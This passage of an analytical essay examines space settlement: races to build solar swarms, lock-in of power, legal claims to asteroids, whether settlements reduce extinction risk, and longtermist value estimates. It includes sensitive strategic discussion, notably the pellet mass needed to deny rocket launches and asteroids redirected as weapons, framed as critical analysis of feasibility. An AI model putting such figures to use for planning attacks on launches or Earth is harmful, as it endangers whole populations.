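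A small difference in growth rate could matter more than the starting date. If one side multiplied its equipment 10 per cent faster, it would complete the 55 doublings needed for a full swarm when the other had completed only 50 and had a thirty-second as much equipment. Sharing the Sun peacefully may not be stable, because anyone who built closer in would shade the collectors further out. Each side would have a reason to keep moving inwards until its equipment began to overheat.

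Critics have made three good objections to the model. The machines needed to start a swarm could also multiply on Earth, so every power that had them would already be racing, and none would wait a year while a rival pulled ahead. If rivals started within a month of each other, the first row of the table would apply and starting first would bring hardly any advantage.

Secrecy is also implausible. A company can't discreetly develop mines, smelters and factories that run themselves in deep space, because that would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme. This would be true even if, as the model's supporters imagine, the company passed off its first collectors as asteroid-mining equipment or worked on the far side of the Sun. The swarm itself would soon become obvious too. Once it caught a millionth of the Sun's light, its waste heat would reach Earth with about a third of the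 energy of full moonlight, unless the builders could aim the heat elsewhere. If the swarm doubled every seven months, it would still be nearly 12 years from completion at that point. A rival that hadn't started by then would have lost the race, but it would have time to send something to wreck the collectors.

The third objection is that one side may win on Earth before any of this begins. Going from today's power use to all the sunlight that reaches Earth would take about 13 doublings, which leaves plenty of room for one country to outgrow the rest. A country that grew 10 per cent faster would only about double its relative size over those 13 doublings, so the longer race in space would reward faster growth much more. But a country twice as strong as its rivals might be able to stop them from launching. The contest for Earth therefore probably matters most, and the contest for the Sun matters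 if no country wins on Earth.

### Could the first to leave shut the door?

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that an early leader could put so much equipment in space or on the high seas that nobody could challenge it, whatever the law was. More drastically, the leader could leave Earth and stop anyone else from following.

In *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025), Moorhouse examines whether space debris could prevent launches. A rocket heading for deep space spends only about eight minutes in the crowded orbits, and debris would currently destroy about one in 2 million such rockets. A chain reaction of accidental collisions, known as Kessler syndrome, could ruin the best orbits for satellites, but even on very pessimistic assumptions it would raise the cost of launching through them by only about 28 per cent.

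Someone could instead release millimetre-sized pellets on purpose. By Moorhouse's formula, the expected number of fatal hits per launch is

E = 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ × M

where M is the mass of the pellets in kilograms, and the chance of getting through is e⁻ᴱ. At ten expected hits, only one rocket in 22,000 would get through. This would take about 59,000 tonnes of pellets, not the 6,000 that Moorhouse gives, because he made a slip in converting kilograms to tonnes. Carrying them up would take nearly 400 Starship flights, or more than two and a half years at the currently permitted rate. Other countries would notice, and launch sites are easy to attack.

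The formula also assumes that every pellet that hits a rocket destroys it. Moorhouse expects the real amount needed to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times larger, even without better protection. A thin outer shield can shatter a small grain before it reaches the hull, and the International Space Station already has such shields. Small grains also fall back to Earth fairly quickly, so the attacker would have to keep replacing them. Bringing sand from the Moon wouldn't help much, since it would take months to settle into a low orbit and most of it would miss.

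In Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, a shorter version of the work, Moorhouse says there may be better methods than debris, and notes that armed forces have probably studied how to destroy missiles while they are still climbing. A power that could shoot down every other country's rockets would not need debris, and would already be close to ruling Earth.

### Why distance might undo lock-in

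No capital could govern the galaxy by giving orders. If a settlement 1,000 light years away rebelled, the news would take 1,000 years to reach the capital, and a fleet would then take even longer to get there. The rebels could have built a swarm of their own long before it arrived. Settlements that rarely heard from one another would also develop different customs and interests, as isolated human societies have.

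Founders could get around the delay by sending enforcers with the settlers. If every ship carried the same stored judges and loyal police, nobody would need to wait for instructions. The plan would then depend on the AIs' interpretation staying stable in millions of places at once, which is the least certain part of the mechanism. But distance could also protect whatever the founders had fixed. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky points out that a computer hosting a digital dictatorship could be light years from anyone who might want to switch it off.

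Divergence could itself be permanent. Finnveden and colleagues include among their examples of lock-in independent groups that leave in different directions and can never again coordinate. Although this would prevent anyone from ruling all the settlements, it would also leave no way to stop the worst of them.

Leaving Earth does not guarantee freedom. For example, workers who rely on their employer for air would find it hard to strike. *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance* uses the history of small colonies to examine what kinds of authoritarian rule might develop in space settlements.

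Competition might change settlers' values even if every founder wanted to preserve them. Robin Hanson made this argument in his 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Suppose ships cross ten light years at a tenth of light speed, so each trip takes 100 years. Careful settlers spend 500 years building a good society before they launch more ships, while hasty ones spend 200. The hasty settlers then spread twice as fast, and after several trips the careful settlers find every new system taken. The frontier ends up full of descendants of those who put the most resources into launching ships and the least into their own settlements. They may use up whatever they find, because anything they save would only go to the next arrivals.

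Hanson's argument is strong if groups that expand quickly also have hasty values, but they may not. Finnveden and colleagues note that AIs might be equally good at practical tasks whatever they ultimately want. A patient group could then expand at full speed and start building its good society a million years later. Selection would still work against scruples that had to be observed during the expansion. Settlers who refused to strip a living planet, or to make minds that suffered at work, would be slower than those who didn't care. Selection also requires competitors, so a single power that controlled every launch from the solar system could set whatever pace it liked.

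### Who owns an asteroid?

The main law on space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under Article II, no country can acquire any part of space by claiming sovereignty, using or occupying it, or any other means. All countries are free to explore and use space, and each is responsible for what its companies do there.

The treaty has no clause on private property. The Space Settlement Institute, which campaigns for settlement, calls this a legal vacuum. But a company's claim to land is worth little unless a government enforces it, and a government that kept everyone else off a piece of the Moon would come very close to appropriating it.

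Countries that support space mining often compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch without owning the ocean. An American law of 2015 lets citizens own and sell what they extract in space. Countries that sign the Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States launched in 2020, agree that extracting resources isn't inherently national appropriation. They also agree to set up temporary "safety zones" around their operations, where others should avoid interfering. As The Space Review explains, the accords aren't binding, and China and Russia, which are planning their own lunar research station, have declined to sign.

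The fishing comparison works for a few tonnes of lunar ice, but not for an industry that could take apart a whole asteroid, or Mercury. A company that owns whatever it removes could remove the entire asteroid, and the ban on owning the asteroid would then make no difference. Neither the treaty nor the accords limit how much of the Sun's light one owner may collect.

Even the present rules may not hold. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a competition for lasting access to the Moon, key locations such as its icy south pole, and the power to write the rules. According to *Return to the Moon* (2026), NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, spoke about the Moon in openly territorial terms, and it was unclear whether his successor would turn this into policy. Any country can also leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice, during which an industry that doubled every seven months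 would more than triple.

### Would the remedies lock things in too?

Toby Ord has proposed that humanity should first make itself safe and then take as long as it needs to work out what it wants before doing anything irreversible, an idea known as the long reflection. Waiting would lose very little territory, since a pause of 1,000 years would put only about one in every 5 million reachable galaxies out of reach.

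A long pause for reflection would be hard to enforce, because a single launch could end it. Somebody would have to inspect every rocket and every large laser for centuries. Anyone able to do that would also be powerful enough to decide how the reflection ended, or to prevent it from ending. A shorter pause on interstellar launches alone would be much easier to police, and would give governments less excuse for monitoring other activities.

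Another approach is to agree in advance how to divide space. MacAskill argues that no method would be neutral. First come, first served favours whoever has the best rockets when settlement begins, and an auction favours whoever is richest. If star systems are easier to defend than to conquer, the first owners could keep them indefinitely. Equal shares sound fairer, and would give each person alive today about 30 of the galaxy's stars. But people born later would get only what others gave them, and the planners would have to decide whether a digital mind that copied itself a million times could claim a million shares. Leases would be better than permanent ownership because they would let later generations divide things differently, but they would probably work only inside the solar system, where someone could enforce them.

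A constitution could also protect its own amendment procedure and leave most other things open. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every pressure except a few that its founders endorse, such as votes or moral argument. This design would still fix who can vote and what counts as a fair argument. The American constitution lets three quarters of the states change almost anything, but no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. That clause was needed to reach agreement in 1787, when the largest state had roughly a dozen times as many people as the smallest, and it still applies now that the ratio is more than 60.

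Rules can also be too easy to change, in which case the first group to win a majority could abolish future votes. A constitution meant to stay revisable therefore has to permanently protect at least the ability to revise it.

AI could make such promises much more binding. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe treaties in which both sides' automated armies verifiably obey the agreement, possibly for ever, even if both governments come to regret it. Countries that distrust each other might find such a treaty very attractive for dividing up the solar system. They would be wiser to include an expiry date. If the treaty lapsed after 50 years, people who knew far more about space could make the next decision, as long as neither side had spent those years preparing to take everything when it ended.

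## Would spreading into space make extinction less likely?

Many people who want to settle space say it would protect humanity from extinction. According to Nautilus, they include Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the former NASA head Michael Griffin. The astrophysicist who debated Tom Murphy on Do the Math called settlement the only long-run protection against almost all existential risks.

The argument is strongest when there are several settlements, each able to survive without the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three settlements has a 10 per cent chance of dying out in any century, independently of the others. The chance that all three die out in the same century is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If survivors always resettle the lost worlds before the next century begins, humanity has about a 99 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. If they never do, the chance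 is about 72 per cent. With a single settlement, it is about 35 per cent.

The risk of extinction is much higher if some dangers can strike every settlement at once. Engineers call such a danger a common cause. If a disaster of this kind has a 5 per cent chance of happening each century, the total risk per century is 5 per cent plus 0.1 per cent of the remaining 95, or about 5.1 per cent, and adding more settlements cannot bring it below 5 per cent.

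Even fragile settlements could make extinction less likely. Suppose that, over a century, Earth's population has a 10 per cent chance of dying out and two weak colonies have a 50 per cent chance each. If those risks are independent, the chance that all three die out is 2.5 per cent. But if founding the colonies also added a risk of more than about 7.7 per cent a century of killing everyone, humanity would be safer without them.

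A refuge also does more to prevent extinction than to save lives. If a disaster killed everyone on Earth and 10,000 settlers survived on Mars, humanity would not be extinct, but more than eight billion people would be dead.

### Which dangers would distance protect against?

| Danger | Would a distant settlement help? | Would it be ready in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid hitting Earth | Yes, even on the Moon or Mars | Probably, because such impacts are so rare |
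| Pandemic | Mostly, since the months-long trip to Mars would reveal many infections before arrival | Perhaps not for one that someone engineers in the next few decades |
| Nuclear war | Yes, unless the war spreads to the settlement | Perhaps not, since war could start at any time |
| Hostile AI | Little within the solar system, perhaps more beyond it | Probably not, if AGI comes soon |
| Black hole or neutron star passing through the solar system | Only around another star | Probably, because this is extremely unlikely |
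| Collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state | Only in galaxies that cosmic expansion has put out of reach | Unknown |

Living far from Earth protects best against some of the rarest dangers. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Milan Ćirković gives the traditional estimate for an asteroid impact that could cause human extinction as about one in 100 million per year, or one in a million per century. He notes that researchers haven't studied well enough whether such an impact would kill everyone. Nuclear wars and pandemics are far more likely this century, but either would have to be extraordinarily severe to leave no survivors on Earth.

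Toby Ord thinks hostile AI would probably affect every planet if it affected one. Matthew Rendall disputes this in *Space settlement and the time of perils*. He argues that an AI sent as data needs a receiver, and that some settlers would cut off contact for religious reasons or to preserve humanity. Only a few such settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

A reader replied that an AI able to wipe out humanity on Earth could send a probe to do the same elsewhere, since today's spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall answered that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down isolated settlers. The reader has the better argument, because an AI that only wanted raw materials would have a reason to go wherever the settlers had gone. Timing is also a problem, since forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI well before any sustainable settlement off Earth.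 The quickest way to build a self-sufficient settlement would be to have AI run its factories, which would expose the settlers to the same danger.

If digital minds in every settlement ran copies of the same software, one hidden fault or computer virus could disable them all, however far apart they were.

### When does a settlement count as a refuge?

If a settlement needs deliveries from Earth, its chance of survival depends on whether civilisation on Earth survives. SelfAwarePatterns' *The real issues with colonizing space* (2019) predicts that early colonies would depend on Earth for many vital things and would die soon after civilisation there if it destroyed itself.

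A space settlement would be a permanent refuge only if it could survive after its last supply ship had arrived. It would have to feed its people, raise healthy children and replace every essential machine, including the machines that make other machines. Making 99 per cent of what it needs wouldn't be enough if the other 1 per cent included the chips that control its air supply. If those chips last 15 years and the settlers have one full set of spares, they have about 30 years to learn to make more. Nobody knows how many people a self-sufficient settlement would need. A settlement of digital minds wouldn't have to raise children, but it would need a chip industry even more urgently.

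A settlement that fails this test could still help after a temporary disaster. If dust from an impact ruined harvests on Earth for ten years, a lunar town with supplies for 20 years could send people back, provided they had a ship that could land without help and their bodies could cope with Earth's gravity.

### Shelters on Earth

A shelter on Earth could do the same job much sooner and more cheaply. It would have gravity, with air and water nearby, and would only have to last until people could live outside again. A thousand people would need roughly 2,000 tonnes of dry food for ten years, which would cost $2 million at $1 per kilogram. Launching that food into orbit would cost another $3 billion at the 2021 price of $1,500 per kilogram, or $200 million at $100 per kilogram, the launch price that would make orbital data centres competitive.

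Ćirković accepts that refuges, food stockpiles and stores of data and DNA could prolong humanity's time on Earth. He thinks many of these measures could work better in space, and that a single biosphere is always more fragile than several. He is right over very long periods, since no shelter could protect people when the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. But for this century, shelters look like a better investment than space settlements against impacts, nuclear war and pandemics. Neither shelters nor early settlements would offer much protection from hostile AI.

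### Could settlement create new dangers?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Dark Skies* (2020), argues that expanding into space would make extinction more likely. He would have humanity stay on Earth for at least the next few centuries. His argument, as summarised by Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, runs roughly like this:

1. Settlers would have to adapt their bodies and technology to places unlike Earth, so their societies would grow apart.
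2. No single government could manage them all, and their differences would lead to conflict.
3. Earth would be an easy target because of its strong gravity. Weapons fall towards it, while defenders have to climb out.
4. Fear of attack could push Earth towards a totalitarian world government.
5. Earth couldn't stop a colony from building dangerous AI.

Deudney worries particularly about redirected asteroids, which, according to Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, he calls "planetoid bombs". Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can in principle push one towards it. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* traces the idea to the aerospace writer Dandridge Cole in the early 1960s, and Carl Sagan made it better known in the 1990s.

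But deflecting an asteroid away from Earth is usually easier than steering one into it. An asteroid heading for the centre of the Earth has to move about 6,400 kilometres to miss. Astronomers call a large asteroid potentially hazardous if its orbit comes within about 7.5 million kilometres of Earth's. Turning a miss of that size into a hit would take about 1,200 times as much push, with the same time before arrival. If defenders noticed with only a tenth of the time left, they would still need less than a hundredth of the attacker's push. An attacker could reduce the difference by waiting for an asteroid due to pass very close, or by making the final push late. A reply to Deudney in The Space Review also concludes that asteroids make poor weapons.

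But natural impacts are so rare that deliberate ones could become the greater danger. If moving asteroids became easy, a 1 in 10,000 chance per century that someone used one to destroy civilisation would be 100 times the natural risk that settlement was meant to protect against.

The Space Review makes the fairer general objection that Deudney doesn't compare each threat with and without settlements. It argues that settlements would turn most of the existential threats it examines into catastrophes that some people survive. Fenwick adds that keeping everyone on Earth could itself require a lot of coercion, and that Deudney says little about AI or digital people.

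Deudney's case is strongest for the first decades or centuries of settlement, because colonies could become powerful enough to threaten Earth well before they could survive without it.

### Could separate species keep the peace?

The philosopher Émile P. Torres (then Phil Torres) made a related argument about more distant settlements in the journal *Futures* in 2018 and summarised it in Nautilus. As people spread, evolution and technology would turn them into different species, with different minds, languages and beliefs. Some might doubt that others were conscious at all. Each group would arm itself for protection, and its neighbours would see the weapons as a threat and arm themselves too. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

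On Earth, a government can break this cycle by enforcing the law. Torres thinks no government could do that between stars, because help would take decades to reach even nearby planets. Deterrence might not work either. With billions of species, the victims of an attack might not know who had attacked them, and powerful enough weapons might leave no survivors to retaliate. A species that merely feared a future attack would then have a reason to attack first.

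John Danaher replies in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) that isolation should make war less likely, because societies that don't compete for resources have little to fight about. Rendall points out that Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war with each other. Ćirković argues that defenders would have an enormous advantage in supplies and information, and could destroy whatever the invaders had come for. The invaders could instead take one of the billions of undefended stars.

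These are good arguments against wars of conquest, but the attackers Torres describes might only want to destroy a rival. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne probes, travelling at 80 per cent of light speed, would hit with the energy of about 215,000 megatons of TNT if it didn't brake. If it were launched from 20 light years away, the light from its launch would reach the target only five years before the probe did. At 99 per cent of light speed, that warning would be about ten weeks.

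Dispersal protects a species better than warning time does. If a species lived in 1,000 scattered habitats and an attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all would be about 1 in 23,000. Any survivors could retaliate if they knew who had attacked, so striking first would be risky. Such a war could kill trillions without causing extinction.

Ćirković also expects minds that are no longer biological to lose the aggression that evolution gave them. This is less convincing, because groups that copy themselves and compete for resources would still be subject to selection. He argues more convincingly that technology could also produce new kinds of people on Earth, where they would live much closer together. If diversity leads to war, staying on Earth therefore wouldn't prevent it.

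Torres recommends choosing the option with the least bad worst case, and calls "every second of delayed colonization" immensely desirable. But extinction is also the worst case if we stay on Earth, so this rule favours staying only if going into space could lead to something worse than extinction, such as suffering on a vast scale. Danaher objects more generally that many ordinary activities would look too dangerous if we gave this much weight to far-fetched possibilities.

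### Dangers that could cross a galaxy

More settlements make it less likely that separate local disasters will kill everyone, but they also mean more people who could start a disaster that spreads. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that without very effective government throughout the galaxy, someone would almost inevitably start such a disaster. Stone's examples include self-replicating machines and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. The most extreme example is vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state and the collapse spreads at nearly the speed of light.

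Suppose again, with invented figures, that each settlement has a 10 per cent chance per century of dying out from a cause that affects only that settlement, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting something that kills everyone everywhere.

| Settlements | Chance that all die out separately | Chance that one destroys them all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.05% |
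| 100 | Almost 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Almost 0% | 63% | 63% |

With these figures, four settlements would be the safest number, and 1,000 would be hardly safer than one. Much smaller risks would also add up in a widely settled galaxy. If each of 100 billion settled systems had a one-in-10¹⁵ chance per century of starting such a disaster, there would be a 63 per cent chance of one within a million years.

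One reader of Stone's post replied that most of these disasters either could be defended against or depend on doubtful physics. Self-replicating machines seem to belong in the first group, since other settlements could fight them. Ćirković puts vacuum decay in the second group. He also calculates that a weapon able to scatter the galaxy's stars would need the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns, and would take at least ten million years to work. If physics rules out every disaster of this kind, the third column of the table is zero and expansion is much safer than Stone thinks. Even if one unstoppable disaster is possible, staying on Earth wouldn't protect us from another species that started it.

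Another reader suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly light speed would put some of our descendants permanently out of danger. Speed alone wouldn't do this, because a threat spreading at light speed would eventually catch anything slower. If it started 1,000 years after a probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed, it would catch the probe 99,000 years later. The expansion of the universe can give permanent protection, however, once it has carried two galaxies out of each other's reach.

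Before then, humanity might need rules that every settlement follows, because they would be hard to introduce after the ships had left. In the interview *Where are the aliens?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Anders Sandberg says that our descendants will eventually be too scattered to coordinate, so we might want to decide beforehand what should be true of all of them. He is also wary of anything that copies itself, because most accidents stay local but a self-replicating one could affect a whole world. The first ships would therefore have to carry a ban on the most dangerous experiments and some way of enforcing it, which would give whoever wrote the ban a great deal of power.

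## How much is such a future worth, and how much should it weigh today?

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent every later generation. The loss looks far larger if those generations could include digital minds around billions of stars. But philosophers disagree about whether lives that never begin are a loss, and about how much a remote chance of such lives should influence decisions now.

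### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, points out that stars are already pouring energy into empty space, where an advanced civilisation could use it to support people. His argument runs as follows:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could support about 10²³ people at once even if all of them were biological. Each second of delay in settling it therefore loses the equivalent of more than ten trillion lives.
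2. Those lives would probably be worth living.
3. A happy life is worth the same whenever it takes place and however many other happy lives there are.
4. Delay is therefore enormously costly.
5. Extinction would be costlier, because then nobody would ever settle anything.
6. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people today can change the date of settlement only by years or decades.
7. Raising the chance that settlement ever happens therefore matters far more than bringing it forward.

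He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, which is 1 per cent of a billion years. This estimate may be too low, because at the rate Ord gives for galaxies becoming unreachable, losing 1 per cent of them would take about 50 million years.

Bostrom aims the argument at utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, but it also works for anyone who thinks a large part of what matters adds up across people and over time. His second premise needs more support than he gives it, because a civilisation able to cross the supercluster might not want to make lives worth living, even if, as he says, it would probably be able to.

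Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delayed expansion. People now often use it for the loss from failed or flawed expansion, as the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes.

### How one chance in a trillion can win

Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) go further in *The case for strong longtermism*, arguing that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They suggest counting everything more than about 100 years away as the far future.

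They compare ways of spending $100. Bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. For work on AI safety, the calculation goes like this:

1. The chance this century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction is 0.1 per cent or more.
2. Spending $1 billion carefully would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes, which lowers the risk by one in 100,000.
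3. A share of $100 lowers it by one in a trillion.
4. If the future holds 100 trillion lives, that is worth 100 lives on average, or 4,000 times as many as the bednets save.

A future of 100 trillion lives doesn't require anyone to leave Earth. The table gives the results for larger futures and for two other ways of spending the money.

| Lives saved on average per $100 | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
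|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

In the Earthbound column, only AI safety beats bednets, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports their AI figures. The case looks much stronger in the middle column, and even someone who expects no digital minds could reach that column's 10¹⁸ by giving humanity a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system. It is hard to be confident that the chance is lower than that.

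Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the world should spend most of its money this way. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure their claim would still hold if 10 per cent of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise distinguish the modest view that the standard arguments establish from a more sweeping one, and don't decide which is more plausible.

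### Will our influence last?

Most effects of what people do today will fade. Extinction looks like an exception because it is permanent. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney asks how long the benefit of preventing it would last.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing extinction would raise the chance that civilisation exists in 1,000 years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He keeps this second figure deliberately low by assuming that all of humanity, working on nothing else for 1,000 years, could raise the chance by only one percentage point. He then credits the $1 million with its share of that work.

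The research stops making a difference once something happens that would leave the world in the same state whether or not the research had been done. A later war might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place. Tarsney calls both kinds of event "exogenous nullifying events". If they happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ.

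In Tarsney's **steady-state model**, civilisation stays on Earth and produces six billion years of healthy life each year. Multiplying that by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ gives 0.00012 years of healthy life for every year the effect lasts. To match the 10,000 years from public health, the effect would have to last about 83 million years on average. Tarsney thinks that is extremely demanding, since a new intelligent species might plausibly evolve on Earth sooner.

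In his **cubic growth model**, settlers start spreading in every direction in 1,000 years' time, at a tenth of light speed. The distance they have covered grows in proportion to time, so the volume they occupy grows as the cube of time. Each star supports 300 million people on average. Until the settlers have filled the Milky Way, the benefit from other stars is roughly proportional to

∫ t³ e⁻ʳᵗ dt = 6 / r⁴

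Halving the rate of events that would cancel the research's effects makes the research about 16 times as valuable. It is worth more than public health if such events happen less than once in about 7,400 years.

The table gives the value of the research as a multiple of the public health programmes.

| One cancelling event, on average, every | Steady state | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
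| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

Nobody knows which row or column is right, and this uncertainty favours the research. Someone might give space settlement a 1 in 1,000 chance, and a further 1 in 1,000 chance that settlers would go a million years between cancelling events. One millionth of 47 million is 47, so the research would still have 47 times the expected value of public health. Tarsney concludes that longtermism passes this test if we simply maximise expected value, but that it may do so only because of very improbable outcomes. He also suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years, not billions or trillions.

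He assumes throughout that the research helps. But a project to study dangerous viruses could release one, and an effect as small as 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ could easily be negative. Multiplying it by an enormous future would then make the project look enormously harmful.

### If the danger never passes

David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that people who think extinction is likely should care less about the very long term. If each century brings a 20 per cent risk of extinction, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of getting through this century, 64 per cent of getting through the next as well, 51 per cent after that, and so on. With v as the value of one century and r now as the risk per century, the expected value of the future is

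v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. Halving the risk in this century alone raises that to 4.5 centuries, and eliminating it raises it to five. If the risk is 0.1 per cent per century, halving this century's risk still adds only half a century, because the future is worth 999 centuries but there is much less risk to remove.

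Growth changes the result only if the risk is low. If the nth century is worth n² times as much as the present one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20 per cent a century, and about five million when it is 0.02 per cent. Tarsney's threshold for the cubic model, one event in 7,400 years, is about 1.3 per cent a century, so the case for the research would also fail in that model if the risk stayed at 20 per cent.

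Many longtermists therefore expect the danger to be temporary, and call the present a "time of perils". The table uses figures from *High risk, low reward* to show how much this assumption affects the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. Values are in multiples of the present century's value, and the risk is 20 per cent per century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
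|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains why wisdom should reduce the risk by a factor of thousands. The economic researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they already do on clean air. Thorstad replies that new technology causes most of the risk, and that safety research can itself be dangerous, as with asteroid deflection. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the danger, which is a large gap for anyone who expects AGI soon.

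Thorstad's argument is much weaker if we are unsure which model is right. Someone who is 99 per cent confident that the risk will stay at 20 per cent, but gives a 1 per cent chance to the best case in the table, should value the cut at about 1.7 centuries instead of 0.1. If settlement also made each safe century a billion times as valuable as this one, that 1 per cent chance would make the cut worth more than a billion centuries like ours. To reject that conclusion, readers would need to be extremely confident that such a future won't happen, or have a reason to ignore small chances. But they are right to object to estimates that leave out later dangers altogether. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that correcting three common errors puts the value of reducing existential risk substantially below leading estimates.

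### When should we ignore a small chance?

If someone must choose between saving a million people for certain and taking a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of saving 10³⁰, the gamble saves a million times as many people on average. But someone who took the gamble a trillion times would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of ever saving anyone. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the willingness to let such tiny chances of huge rewards outweigh everything else.

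Ignoring small chances also causes problems. If a million factories each ignored a one-in-a-million chance of killing a worker, they would kill one on average. Some probabilities are tiny only because we have divided a big project into small contributions. One donor's $1 million might change the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, but a government deciding on a whole programme of pandemic defences could change it by much more.

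The programme as a whole has a respectable probability of preventing extinction, but considering it as a whole doesn't make a galaxy full of digital minds any more likely. Tarsney thinks the advantage of long-term projects could depend on a set of assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, though on more optimistic figures it might be 10⁻⁸ or more. One of his anonymous reviewers suggested that the chance of very fast travel and stars surrounded by computers could be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. That looks absurdly confident, but it shows how much estimates can differ. Nobody has found a widely accepted rule for when a probability is too small to count.

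### Is it good to create happy people?

Some philosophers think we have reason to improve people's lives but no reason to create more people just because they would be happy. On this "person-affecting" view, nobody is worse off for never having existed, so it is no loss if the galaxies stay empty. Extinction would still be terrible for the eight billion people alive now.

On this view, work on AI safety goes from 4,000 times as good as bednets to about a third as good. Spending $1 billion to cut the risk by one in 100,000 would save 80,000 present lives on average, while spending it on bednets would save 250,000. But this calculation used a very low estimate of AI risk. Greaves and MacAskill also cite a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 per cent, and at that level the $1 billion spent on AI safety would save four million present lives. Preventing extinction can therefore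 save more lives than bednets for the same money, even if future people don't count.

Bostrom adds that people who hold this view have more reason to hurry. If technology might let some people now alive live for thousands of years, some of them lose that chance with every year of delay. Those who hold this view would have to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe.

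Most people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think it wrong to create miserable ones. If they are right, a vast digital population could make the future worse but never better. The opposite view, that every happy life adds value, leads to what Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". On this view, a swarm of 10²⁴ minds whose lives were barely worth living would be better than one of 10²¹ minds, each 100 times as happy, because the first has ten times the total happiness. Builders could face this choice, since digital minds might be cheap to make by the trillion.

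### Surviving is not enough

In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill argues that a civilisation could survive and still achieve very little of its potential. In his example, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and, if it survives, achieves 10 per cent of the value of the best future it could have. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the value of that best future.

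Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise the 8 per cent to 10, a gain of 2 points. Making sure that survivors achieved the best possible future would raise it to 80, a gain of 72 points. By this measure, falling short of the best possible future is a problem 36 times as large as the risk of extinction.

MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the low figure for quality in one of the essays, *No Easy Eutopia*. They argue that a single moral mistake could waste most of a future's value, and that people who make such mistakes rarely notice. Slave-owners thought their societies were decent, and future critics may think we are making a similar mistake with factory farming. A rich, peaceful and free civilisation could still mistreat its digital minds, or use most of the stars for something pointless. If a future's value were the product of five separate factors, and people managed 60 per cent on each,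 they would achieve about 8 per cent of the possible value.

Several objections apply:

- **The best possible future may be the wrong standard.** If a million happy worlds are not much better than a thousand, a pleasant civilisation that stayed near the Sun might already have most of the value. MacAskill's low figure depends heavily on value continuing to grow with resources.
- **Nobody knows what the best future is.** It is fairly clear how to make a pandemic less likely, but much less clear how to improve morals for a million years. MacAskill accepts that quality is probably harder to influence.
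- **Later generations can fix things.** They may know more than we do, provided that nothing has locked in our mistakes.
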